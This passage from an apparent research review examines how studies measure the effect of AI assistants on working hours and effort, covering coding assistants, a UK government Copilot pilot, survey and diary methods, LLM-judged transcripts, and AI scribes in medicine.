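The assistant helps developers in the last row, but they work a longer week than before. Pull requests also vary in size, and the count would rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR's engineer did twice as many pull requests in an unchanged working day, which would appear as a doubling in a study of output and as no change in a study of hours.

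*GenAI and the nature of work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) summarizes another study of GitHub Copilot, in which Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues looked at which kinds of work open-source developers chose. GitHub gave free access to the maintainers of the most popular projects, so the researchers could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. GitHub did not assign access at random, but developers close to the cut-off should be much alike.

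With the assistant, coding's share of developers' activity rose by about 12 percent, while the share of project management, such as sorting through bug reports, fell by about 25 percent. The developers also worked more on their own, because they could do things that had previously required talking to other people.

Microsoft's office trial did not detect this change in the mix of tasks, but the two results are compatible. Open-source maintainers mostly decide for themselves what to work on, while office workers need the agreement of colleagues. A change is also easier to detect on GitHub, which labels each activity by type, than in Outlook, which does not record what an email is for.

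However, shares of time cannot show whether anyone worked less. Suppose a maintainer spends 10 hours a week on coding and 10 on project management. If the assistant changes this to 12 hours of coding and 8 of project management, coding's share rises from 50 to 60 percent. The share would also rise to 60 percent if the maintainer spent 15 hours on coding and still spent 10 on project management, but the total would then rise from 20 hours to 25.

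## Recording time and mental effort

GitHub doesn't record enough of an open-source maintainer's working time to show whether they work 20 or 25 hours a week. Researchers who study AI assistants mostly use six instruments to record or estimate time, and each leaves out part of the working day.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of time saved | The user's impression of the effect | Total hours worked | Usually too high | A minute per person |
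| Time diary | The whole day, period by period | Very short tasks | Forgetting and rounding | Perhaps 15 minutes per person per day |
| Prompts at random moments | What the person is doing, and how it feels | Everything between prompts | Large for one person, small for a big group | Seconds per prompt, but many interruptions |
| Screen recording | Every action on the screen | Thinking, phone calls, paper | Unclear moments that labellers have to interpret | Hours of labelling, and loss of privacy |
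| Telemetry | Time-stamped activity in certain programs | Work in other programs or away from the computer | Depends on the rule that turns clicks into hours | Low once the software is in place |
| AI transcripts judged by a language model | Work done with the assistant | Work done without it | Off by a factor of two or three, mostly too high | Low, plus checks against human estimates |

### Asking people how much time they save

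Most employers ask workers whether AI saves them time, but workers can misjudge this. METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They were working on large and difficult programs, where anyone might lose track of time, but Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar mistake on tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56.

One study used 24 tasks that people could finish in under five minutes without help. Twelve were easier versions of the other twelve. In one of three experiments, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with help, either from AI or from another person. A second sample of 1,001 people did four tasks each, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot, chosen at random, while a hidden timer ran.

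| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Seconds saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their own speed well but expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. AI saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance, and it added ten seconds on the easier versions of the task.

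Using AI did not correct the mistaken belief that it saves time on easy tasks. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than those who had worked alone to agree that the easy tasks were faster by hand. They also chose AI for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. In another experiment, 498 people used AI on 47 percent of tasks, although a separate group had predicted 33 percent. People answering questionnaires may therefore understate how often they use AI and overstate what they gain from it.

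These tasks were tiny, and the time spent writing a prompt matters less when the task would otherwise take a day. Yu and colleagues also recruited people online who had little at stake, and tested their predictions, whereas workplace surveys rely on recollections. Recollections are not obviously more accurate, though. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, in which 86.5 percent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but overall, physicians' impressions were not associated with the measured change in their time.

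### A national pilot without a control group

The UK government relied on users' impressions of how much time they saved when it gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies between October and December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which it converts into 13 working days a year.

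The average time saving comes from 7,115 users who each chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Users could not report losing time to Copilot, so those who did could lower the average only as far as zero.

The people who replied were also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2 percent of them had never used it, while usage records showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that fifth saved no time and the others saved the average reported in the survey, the overall average would be about 21 minutes.

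Corrections of this kind cannot make up for the lack of a control group of similar staff without licences. The pilot's final month ran into the Christmas holidays, when many people work less with or without Copilot. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved. The 13 days are therefore what the savings would add up to over a year if every reported minute were real, and even then people might spend that time on additional work.

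The pilot's other headline result is that 82 percent of users would not want to go back to working without Copilot, but satisfaction is a weak indicator of time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86 percent of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, yet around 60 percent reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34.

A better questionnaire would let people report lost time as well as saved time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) puts the average reduction in working time at 3.8 percent among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of the users reported almost no change, and a small group reported that AI had lengthened their work.

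### A few people report most of the savings

The spread of reported time savings can matter more than the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers. Of the workers, 33 percent used AI for work at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Nine percent reported saving eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

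The total therefore depends mainly on the largest answers, which are also the hardest to believe without a check. In METR's survey of technical workers, the largest claims that METR could check against public work were overstated. Some of the Northeastern respondents may really save a day a week, but the British method would have hidden them, because an hour a day is at most five hours a week. Researchers should publish the whole distribution and ask the people who report the largest savings to keep a diary for a week or two.

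Lazer and colleagues used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity instead of a random sample. Weighting can correct the mix of ages, but it can't correct the bias that arises if panel members like new software more than the general population does.

They also asked workers whether their employer had expected more work since AI became available. Among those who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said yes, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few colleagues used it. This is consistent with task expansion, but demanding employers may also be the ones who push AI hardest.

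### Why "time saved" has no fixed meaning

An honest and observant worker can still give several correct answers when asked how much time AI saves. Suppose the housing analyst used to work 40 hours a week and write 20 reports at an hour each. With the assistant, the analyst writes 24 reports in 12 hours, spends 5 hours on a tenant survey that would take 25 hours by hand, and does 20 hours of other work.

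| What the analyst compares | Hours saved |
|---|---|
| This week's length with the old week's | 3 |
| The 20 reports of the old week, by hand and with the assistant | 10 |
| This week's 24 reports, by hand and with the assistant | 12 |
| This week's reports and survey, by hand and with the assistant | 32 |

The last answer implies that the analyst would otherwise have worked 69 hours, which nobody would have done. As METR (2026) showed with its three measures of uplift, the result depends on which tasks one measures. METR suspects that people who answer company surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now, which gives the largest estimate. Survey questions about savings should therefore specify the tasks. To measure workload, it is simpler to ask people how many hours they worked and let the researcher calculate the difference.

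Measured time savings also depend on when timing stops. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked and finishes in six. If timing stops there, the second analyst appears to save 28 minutes more than the first, although somebody will probably spend longer than that on the errors.

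Lijo's remedy is to have an auditor check finished work from both groups without knowing which is which, and then to calculate a break-even cost:

break-even cost per error = minutes saved per task ÷ additional errors per task

If the assistant saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if fixing an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours.

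Even with perfect timings, researchers must choose how to average them. Suppose an assistant stretches a 10-minute email to 20 minutes and cuts a 300-minute report to 200. Total time falls from 310 minutes to 220, a saving of 29 percent. A regression on the logarithm of time, the method METR used for its developers, gives both tasks equal weight and shows a slowdown of about 15 percent. Lijo reanalysed METR's 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on the average. Researchers studying the length of the working week need the ratio of total times, because long tasks take up more of the week than short ones.

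### Hours from memory, diaries and random prompts

Asking users how many hours they worked, instead of how many AI saved them, means they don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, but they still have to answer from memory. According to *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002), most people take 3 to 10 seconds to say how many hours they work in a week, which is too short to add up seven days. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared such answers with the same people's diaries in American and Belgian surveys. It found that people overestimated their hours by 5 to 10 percent, and that most of the error came from those who claimed long weeks. Government Executive (2012) reports that Americans who claim to work 75 hours a week work closer to 50 according to their diaries.

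In a 40-hour week, an error of 5 to 10 percent is two to four hours, as large as any saving a trial is likely to find. The error matters less when there is a control group. If everyone exaggerates by 7.5 percent, true averages of 40 and 37 hours become 43 and 39.8, and the difference is still about three hours. But if the assistant changes how busy people feel, one group will exaggerate more than the other, which biases the comparison.

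A time diary makes it harder to exaggerate working hours because the person accounts for the whole day in order, so an extra hour of work has to come out of lunch, travel or sleep. In *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*, Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019) asked 148 people to keep a diary for a day while wearing a camera and a device that measures movement, to compare the timing, order and length of activities. A trial of an assistant could do a cheaper check by comparing a few dozen diaries with computer logs.

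Time diaries miss brief activities, such as typing a prompt over lunch. A diary for studying AI use needs a column for anything else the person was doing at the same time and a box for whether the assistant was involved. Few people will fill this in every day for six months, so researchers should choose a few days at random for each person, including weekends.

The alternative is to interrupt people at random moments and ask about the present, which relies little on memory. *Understanding Everyday Communication Patterns, Stress, and Productivity in Hybrid Work* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which participants got four short surveys by text message each working day, at the start and end of their working hours and at two random times in between. They reported where they were and rated their stress and productivity from 0 to 100.

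Adding the question "What are you doing?" to the prompts lets researchers measure time as well. If people are checking AI output at 20 percent of random prompts, they spend about 20 percent of the sampled time on it. For a share p from n independent prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). One analyst answering ten random prompts in a week would get an estimate of 20 percent, give or take 25 points, which is too imprecise to use. A hundred analysts answering ten prompts a week for four weeks would give 4,000 answers and a margin of about 1.2 points, or somewhat more because one person's days resemble each other.

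Prompts sent only during official working hours cannot measure how long people work, so researchers would have to send them through the evening too. If a person is working at 45 percent of prompts spread over 16 waking hours, the working day is about 7.2 hours. People also tend to ignore prompts when they are busiest, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this bias.

### Screen recordings and telemetry

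Screen recordings show what people do between prompts. METR's labellers had to classify about 51,000 ten-second steps of developers' video, but this gave more detail than any developer could have recalled. However, when the screen is still, a recording doesn't show whether the person is reading, thinking or taking a break, and few employees would accept being recorded for months.

Telemetry can run for months without anyone noticing, but it needs a rule for turning clicks into hours, like the 15-minute rule for email sessions in Microsoft's trial. Researchers could calibrate such a rule by recording a few volunteers. If the recordings show 25 minutes of email work per hour of email sessions, they could multiply session time by 25/60. They would need separate calibrations for people with and without the assistant, because an assistant that groups email work together changes the proportion.

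### Transcripts judged by a language model

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session. In February 2026, METR tested whether these transcripts could replace expensive trials, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January.

1. GPT-4o, a language model, summarises what the agent did in each session and keeps the changes to the code.
2. GPT-5, a stronger model, acts as judge. It estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful results. Failed and abandoned requests count as zero, and so does setting up the agents.
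3. The researcher divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message.
4. The judge's estimate divided by the person's active time gives a time savings factor for the day.

If the judge estimates six hours for a day's results and the person typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows, or two hours, the factor is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The staff's factors of about 1.5 to 13 come from this calculation.

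Counting ten-minute windows is crude because a message that takes 20 seconds to type counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading code without typing counts as nothing. The judge's estimates are less certain still. METR compared them with 34 estimates by staff and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and higher in most cases.

METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on the staff's real gains for reasons besides the judge's generosity. Staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have been faster by hand than a general engineer. Some of the work was Cadillac tasks they would not otherwise have done. The transcripts also cover only the part of the day that people spent with Claude Code. Somebody who is four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours has done 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5.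 When several staff estimated their own speed-up over a few days, every estimate was below the judge's. The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other AI tools, so a person who gained even more from a chatbot on other work could exceed it.

A savings factor also doesn't measure how long people work, and a high factor doesn't imply a short week. The person with the highest factor, 11.6, used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day on 26 days in January. The person with the lowest, 2.1, used it for 1.3 hours a day on 11 days. Agents may have run unattended for some of the 11.3 hours, and METR did not compare January with an earlier month, so it is unclear whether AI lengthened that person's days.

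In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how workers in each US occupation divide their time among the tasks in the O*NET catalogue. They ran into another problem with asking a model for durations. When they multiplied the model's durations by how often workers do each task, the totals exceeded the hours people work. For example, an analyst might have four reports, two meetings and 30 emails a day. Estimates of an hour per report, an hour per meeting and six minutes per email each look reasonable, but they add up to nine hours.

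They therefore asked GPT-5.2 only which of two tasks takes longer, and computed durations that fit these rankings as far as possible while filling a seven-hour day:

(frequency₁ × duration₁) + (frequency₂ × duration₂) + … = 7 hours

This gave time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks. To check the rankings, the researchers asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The computed rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's ranking did. Weighting tasks by time can change conclusions substantially. Language models could speed up 44 percent of a massage therapist's listed tasks, but those tasks fill only 16 percent of the therapist's time.

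An employer could use such shares to decide which tasks are worth timing. The shares can't show whether an assistant makes the day longer, because the method fixes the day at seven hours. It also assumes that nobody does two tasks at once, which is no longer true of people who work with agents.

### Timing somebody who runs several agents

Some developers in METR's follow-up trial reported that they struggled to time their tasks because they often did unrelated work while an agent was busy (METR, 2026).

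Starting at 9:00, a developer spends half an hour instructing an agent on task A, then half an hour instructing another on task B. From 10:00 to 13:00 the developer writes a document by hand (task C). The developer then checks A until 14:00, returns to the document until 15:30, and checks B until 17:00.

| Task | Start to finish | Developer's own time | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with an agent | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |
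| B, with an agent | 7.5 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| C, without AI | 5.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Total | 18 hours | 8 hours | 18.5 hours |

The start-to-finish times add up to 18 hours of work in an eight-hour day. AI saved 17 percent of the start-to-finish time on A and 6 percent on B, but 75 percent of the developer's own time on each. Start-to-finish time matters to a customer waiting for the result, but only the developer's own time adds up to the working day.

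To record time, researchers need to assign every minute to exactly one task. METR did this for one person's transcripts by splitting each ten-minute window equally among the sessions in which the person typed, so two sessions in the same window got five minutes each. For diaries and recordings, a few conventions cover most other cases. If a developer only waits for an agent, the wait counts as working time on that agent's task. If they write a document while waiting, the time counts toward the document. If they go to lunch, it counts as a break unless they keep checking on the agent.

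Researchers should measure the length of the workday from a separate record of when work starts, stops and pauses. If the tasks add up to seven hours and the day lasted eight, the developer may have spent the other hour switching between agents or watching them, and that time should be reported separately. The hours an agent runs overnight don't count as the developer's work, but any time the developer spends checking its progress in bed does. These checks take seconds but can still spoil an evening, so researchers should record how many there are as well as how long they take.

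In METR's early-2025 trial, developers did their tasks one at a time. METR now thinks this design may understate the gains from agents, and recommends that future trials use larger tasks or let developers work on several at once. As tasks overlap more, the time recorded for each one becomes less meaningful, and the case for recording the whole day becomes stronger.

### Measuring effort

Researchers usually measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how hard they worked, how frustrated they felt and how well they think they did. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those the person considers most important. The questionnaire takes a minute or two to complete.

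Yu and colleagues measured effort on a seven-point scale in their experiments with short tasks. When participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, average effort was 2.36 without it and 1.74 with it, although the time hardly differed. A study that measured only time would have missed this difference in effort. People had predicted a larger reduction, from 2.66 to 1.76. When participants could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, 2.11 against 1.99. This may only be because people turn to AI when they find a task hard.

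Ratings record how work feels, and people can stop noticing a strain once they are used to it. Reaction-time probes are meant to avoid this problem. In the tactile detection-response task, which researchers developed to study distracted drivers, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they feel it. The more attention the main task takes, the more slowly they respond.

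In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), White, Rose and colleagues used this method with 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of Java code, three with access to Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen and three without. After each piece, they answered four questions about the code without AI and then rated the effort. The researchers left out responses recorded while students were typing prompts, because typing slows the button press.

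| | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Reaction time, whole task | 11.2 percent slower |
| Reaction time while reading | 12.7 percent slower |
| Reaction time during the questions | 6.9 percent slower |
| Ratings of effort and difficulty | No clear difference |
| Correct answers out of four | 3.22 with AI, 3.23 without |

A student who normally responds in 400 milliseconds would need about 445 with AI. White and colleagues attribute this delay to having to both understand the code and manage the chatbot. They think the delay during the questions, when students no longer had the chatbot, suggests that students had understood the code less thoroughly, although their answers were just as good.

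Students rated the work about as easy with AI as without it, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. This result is less certain than the one for reaction times. The experiment collected 8,048 usable reaction times but only six sets of ratings per student, so it could detect much smaller differences in reaction time. Slower reactions may also reflect deeper engagement with the code. Because students had to spend a minimum time on each piece, the experiment couldn't show whether AI would have let them finish sooner. Experienced developers with an assistant built into their editor might react differently.

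Participants won't wear a vibrating motor for six months, so long trials will have to rely mostly on ratings of mental effort. The analyst may find each report less tiring with the assistant and still end the day more exhausted, after writing five reports instead of four and switching between them and the tenant survey all afternoon. Ratings after single tasks would show an improvement, so researchers also need ratings at the end of the day, or at random moments during it, from people with and without the assistant.

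## Measuring per task, per shift or per week: AI scribes in medicine

Researchers who study doctors have better data than most, because health record software logs its users all day and into the evening. An AI scribe drafts the note of each visit from a recording, and the doctor then checks and signs it. Researchers can use the logs to see whether time saved on a note is also saved over the shift, the evening and the week. To compare part-time and full-time doctors, they usually divide the logged minutes by the number of visits or by the hours of booked appointments, which can hide added work.

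Suppose a doctor spends 24 hours a week in half-hour appointments and another 9 hours on records. An AI scribe speeds up the notes, and the clinic books eight more visits a week.

| | Without the scribe | With the scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a week | 48 | 56 | 17 percent more |
| Record work outside appointments, per visit | 11.3 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 13 percent less |
| The same work, per 8 hours of appointments | 3 hours | 2.6 hours | 13 percent less |
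| The same work, per week | 9 hours | 9.1 hours | 1 percent more |
| Whole working week | 33 hours | 37.1 hours | 12 percent more |

Both 13 percent savings are correct, but the doctor still works four hours a week longer because using the scribe increased the number of tasks or shifts that the researchers divided by.

### Minutes per note

Studies that measure how long doctors spend writing notes can show whether a scribe speeds up the task it was built for. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 doctors from 14 specialties were each assigned Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or no scribe.

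Compared with the control group, doctors using Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5 percent (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent). Doctors using DAX cut theirs by 1.7 percent, with an interval from 9.4 percent less to 5.9 percent more. These results don't establish that Nabla is the better product. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and reports a 7.8 percent advantage for Nabla, but the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

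Doctors used the scribes in about a third of their visits. The 9.5 percent saving in note-writing time is an average over all notes, including those that doctors with Nabla wrote without it. If the whole saving came from the 29.5 percent of visits in which they used Nabla, it would be about 32 percent of the time in those notes. A hospital planning its staffing needs the 9.5 percent figure, though a vendor could advertise the larger one.

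Doctors with DAX reported a lower task load, although their notes took about as long as before. On a 400-point scale, doctors' ratings of their task load fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, relative to the control group. The doctors knew that they had a scribe, so some of the relief may come from expecting to feel better.

Results from other studies vary widely. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports an average reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a 1.10 reduction to a 0.61 increase, and rates this evidence as low certainty.

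### Evenings and days off

Doctors often notice their workload most in the notes left over for the evening. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial that measured the time spent on these notes. The 66 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at clinics run by the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them received an AI scribe made by the company Abridge, but in three randomly assigned waves, so those still waiting served as the control group.

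According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the scribe cut time on notes by 0.36 hours a day and work outside working hours by 0.50 hours a day. Scores for exhaustion and detachment from others at work fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62). The saving outside working hours depends on a few extreme days. When the researchers dropped the highest 3 percent of daily observations, it shrank to 0.19 hours, with an interval reaching zero. The saving on notes barely changed when they dropped the highest 0.5 percent.

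Afshar and Baumann attribute the extreme values to their scaling of each day's log to an eight-hour working day. A doctor who sees patients for one hour and then spends an hour on records is counted as doing eight hours of record work per eight hours of clinic. If the doctor sees patients for only half an hour and does the same hour of records, the figure is sixteen. Short clinic days like these can dominate an average.

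Researchers also disagree about what counts as after hours. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, counted record work done between 5:30 pm and 7 am or on weekends and holidays. Other studies count any record work done outside the doctor's scheduled appointments. If a doctor keeps Thursday afternoon free of appointments and spends it writing notes, only the second definition counts those hours as after-hours work.

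At the University of Chicago, Pearlman and colleagues compared 125 clinicians who used a scribe with 478 who did not, weighting the groups to make them similar. Users spent 2.4 fewer minutes per appointment in the record, including 1.8 fewer minutes in notes, but their after-hours time per appointment did not change significantly. Because their number of appointments did not change significantly either, it is reasonable to multiply the time saved per appointment by the number of appointments. At about 105 appointments a month, the saving is roughly an hour a week.

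Scribes can push work into the evening. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* discusses an earlier product that sent each draft to a human reviewer before the doctor saw it. Doctors using it billed for more work but spent more time in the record after hours, possibly because the drafts arrived too late to finish during the day. Newer scribes return a draft in about a minute or less, but somebody still has to check it. A study at Providence, a health system in the western United States, followed 1,547 users and found that time in notes fell soon after they started, while after-hours work fell only gradually (Providence, 2026). Robyn Husa, the study's lead author, suspects that clinicians at first went back over the AI's notes in the evening, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. A two-month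 trial could therefore miss a later drop in after-hours work.

Doctors' own estimates of the time they save are a poor substitute for log data. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to the log, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different people and different hours, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the doctors' error.

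### Minutes per eight scheduled hours

The largest of these comparisons is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026). It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. Clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to have one, so the researchers used difference-in-differences.

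| | Before the scribe | Estimated effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the record, per 8 scheduled hours | 7.36 hours | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Time on documentation, per 8 scheduled hours | 2.68 hours | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| Record work outside scheduled hours, per 8 scheduled hours | 3.53 hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
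| Visits per week | 28.2 | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |

Scheduled hours are the hours set aside for patients. Total record time fell by less than documentation time, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the difference checking notes, answering messages and reviewing test results. They did not measure how clinicians used that time.

The increase of 0.49 visits is relative to the control group. Visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. Without a control group, researchers might have concluded that scribes lead doctors to see fewer patients.

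The three time measures do not reflect the added visits. If a clinician adds a clinic session and does the usual amount of record work for it, weekly hours rise but the time per eight scheduled hours stays the same. The main analysis also adjusted the time measures for the number of visits, which further removes the effect of added visits. Results without that adjustment were similar, but they were still divided by scheduled hours.

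We can estimate how much of the saved time the added visits used up if we assume that each one took as long as an average visit, both in the appointment and on records afterwards.

1. Adopters did 3.53 hours of record work outside every 8 scheduled hours, so 8 scheduled hours meant 11.53 hours of work, or 692 minutes.
2. An additional 0.49 visits on top of 28.2 is an increase of 1.74 percent, and 1.74 percent of 692 minutes is 12.0 minutes.
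3. The scribe saved 13.4 minutes of record time, so the added visits absorbed 12.0 ÷ 13.4, or about 90 percent of it.

This is the same rebound as in the fuel studies. If visits last half an hour, clinicians saved about 24 minutes a week on medical records and spent about 21 of them on additional patients. That share is the same for any length of visit, because longer visits increase both numbers in proportion.

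The 90 percent is uncertain. With the saving held at 13.4 minutes, the share ranges from 31 to 148 percent across the confidence interval for visits. It also depends on the assumption about visit length. If clinicians saw the additional patients in time they would otherwise have spent idle, only the record work afterwards lengthens their week, and the share drops to about 27 percent. Nobody required them to book more patients, and Rotenstein and colleagues think some visits may have gone into time that was already available.

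The same calculation for some of the groups in the study gives very different answers.

| Adopters | Visits a week before | Record time saved per 8 scheduled hours | Added visits a week | Share of the saving absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.2 | 13.4 minutes | 0.49 | 90 percent |
| Primary care | 36.3 | 25.0 minutes | 0.18 | 14 percent |
| Medical specialties | 24.8 | 9.9 minutes | 0.67 | 188 percent |
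| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 30.2 | 21.3 minutes | 1.02 | 113 percent |

Primary care clinicians kept most of their saving, and would have kept about a third of it even at the top of the interval for added visits. Medical specialists added more work than they saved. Even at the bottom of their interval, the added visits would have absorbed about 80 percent of their saving. One plausible reason for the difference is that primary care clinicians already had fuller schedules, with little room for another patient. The study did not test this, and it was not designed to compare rebounds between groups.

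The divisor affects the result for after-hours work in the same way. This work fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about 1.5 percent. If scheduled hours grew by 1.7 percent, as visits did, clinicians did about as much record work outside their schedule each week as before.

Yet trials find that exhaustion falls. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to account fully for the lower burnout in earlier research. Participants in Afshar and Baumann's interviews spoke of paying more attention to the patient and having less to keep in mind, which suggests another cause. Clinicians' workload may therefore be lighter even if their hours stay the same.

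### Minutes per shift

Emergency doctors work shifts of a set length and see whoever arrives, so the clearest things to measure are how much they get done in a shift and how long they stay afterwards. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) examined 10,344 visits to 100 doctors at Stanford over 13 months. The doctors decided at each visit whether to use the scribe, and used it in 18.2 percent of visits.

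| Change with the scribe | Per visit that used it | Per shift, if used for all 20 visits | Per shift, at the actual rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation during the shift | 72.6 seconds less | 24 minutes less | 4.4 minutes less |
| Documentation after the shift | 9.1 seconds more | 3 minutes more | 0.6 minutes more |
| All time in the record | 56.6 seconds less | 19 minutes less | 3.4 minutes less |

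Preiksaitis and colleagues give the 24-minute figure and state that it assumes 20 visits with the scribe. The last column multiplies the same results by 18.2 percent. Total record time fell less than documentation time during the shift, partly because doctors did some of the work later. Preiksaitis and colleagues think doctors may have chosen to do the final edits after their shifts. A study that measured only time during the shift would have counted this later work as time saved.

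The comparison could be misleading if doctors saved the scribe for simple cases. Patients seen with the scribe were younger and less seriously ill, and 30 percent of their visits were by video, compared with 10 percent of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences. They also checked tasks unrelated to notes, such as ordering tests, and found little difference there, which is evidence against a hidden preference for easy patients. In another check, they shuffled the scribe labels at random among each doctor's own visits 200 times and found an average effect near zero, but this doesn't rule out such a preference. Shuffling breaks any link between the scribe and note time, including one caused by doctors choosing easy patients, so the average would be near zero either way.

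The log stops counting after five seconds without activity, so if a doctor reads a draft for a minute without touching the screen, it may record very little of that time. Checking a draft involves more reading and less typing than writing a note, so the log may overstate the time saved.

The result also depends on how doctors worked before. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* covers more than 198,000 emergency visits. Compared with no scribe, an AI scribe cut documentation by 1.6 minutes per note and a human scribe by 3.3 minutes, but neither raised the doctors' hourly productivity. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes a pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaces human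 scribes with AI may therefore give its doctors more work, even if every study comparing AI scribes with no scribe finds a saving.

### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors also answer messages that patients send through the record system. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tested AI drafts of these answers at UC San Diego Health. The study randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, with 70 colleagues as another comparison group.

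Time spent reading, measured from opening a message to starting an answer, rose by 21.8 percent with drafts (interval 5.2 to 41.0 percent). Doctors now had both the message and the draft to read. Time spent writing fell by 5.9 percent, which chance could explain, and the answers became 17.9 percent longer. A study that timed only the writing would have missed the increase in reading time.

Minutes per message also leave out the number of messages. In the first three weeks, doctors with drafts sent 788 replies, up from 713 in the three weeks before, while replies fell in both groups without drafts. The rise may well be chance rather than task expansion, since each group had about 25 doctors and the delayed group's count fell from 781 to 746 when it got its drafts. A larger study could determine whether drafts increase replies by counting replies per doctor per week.

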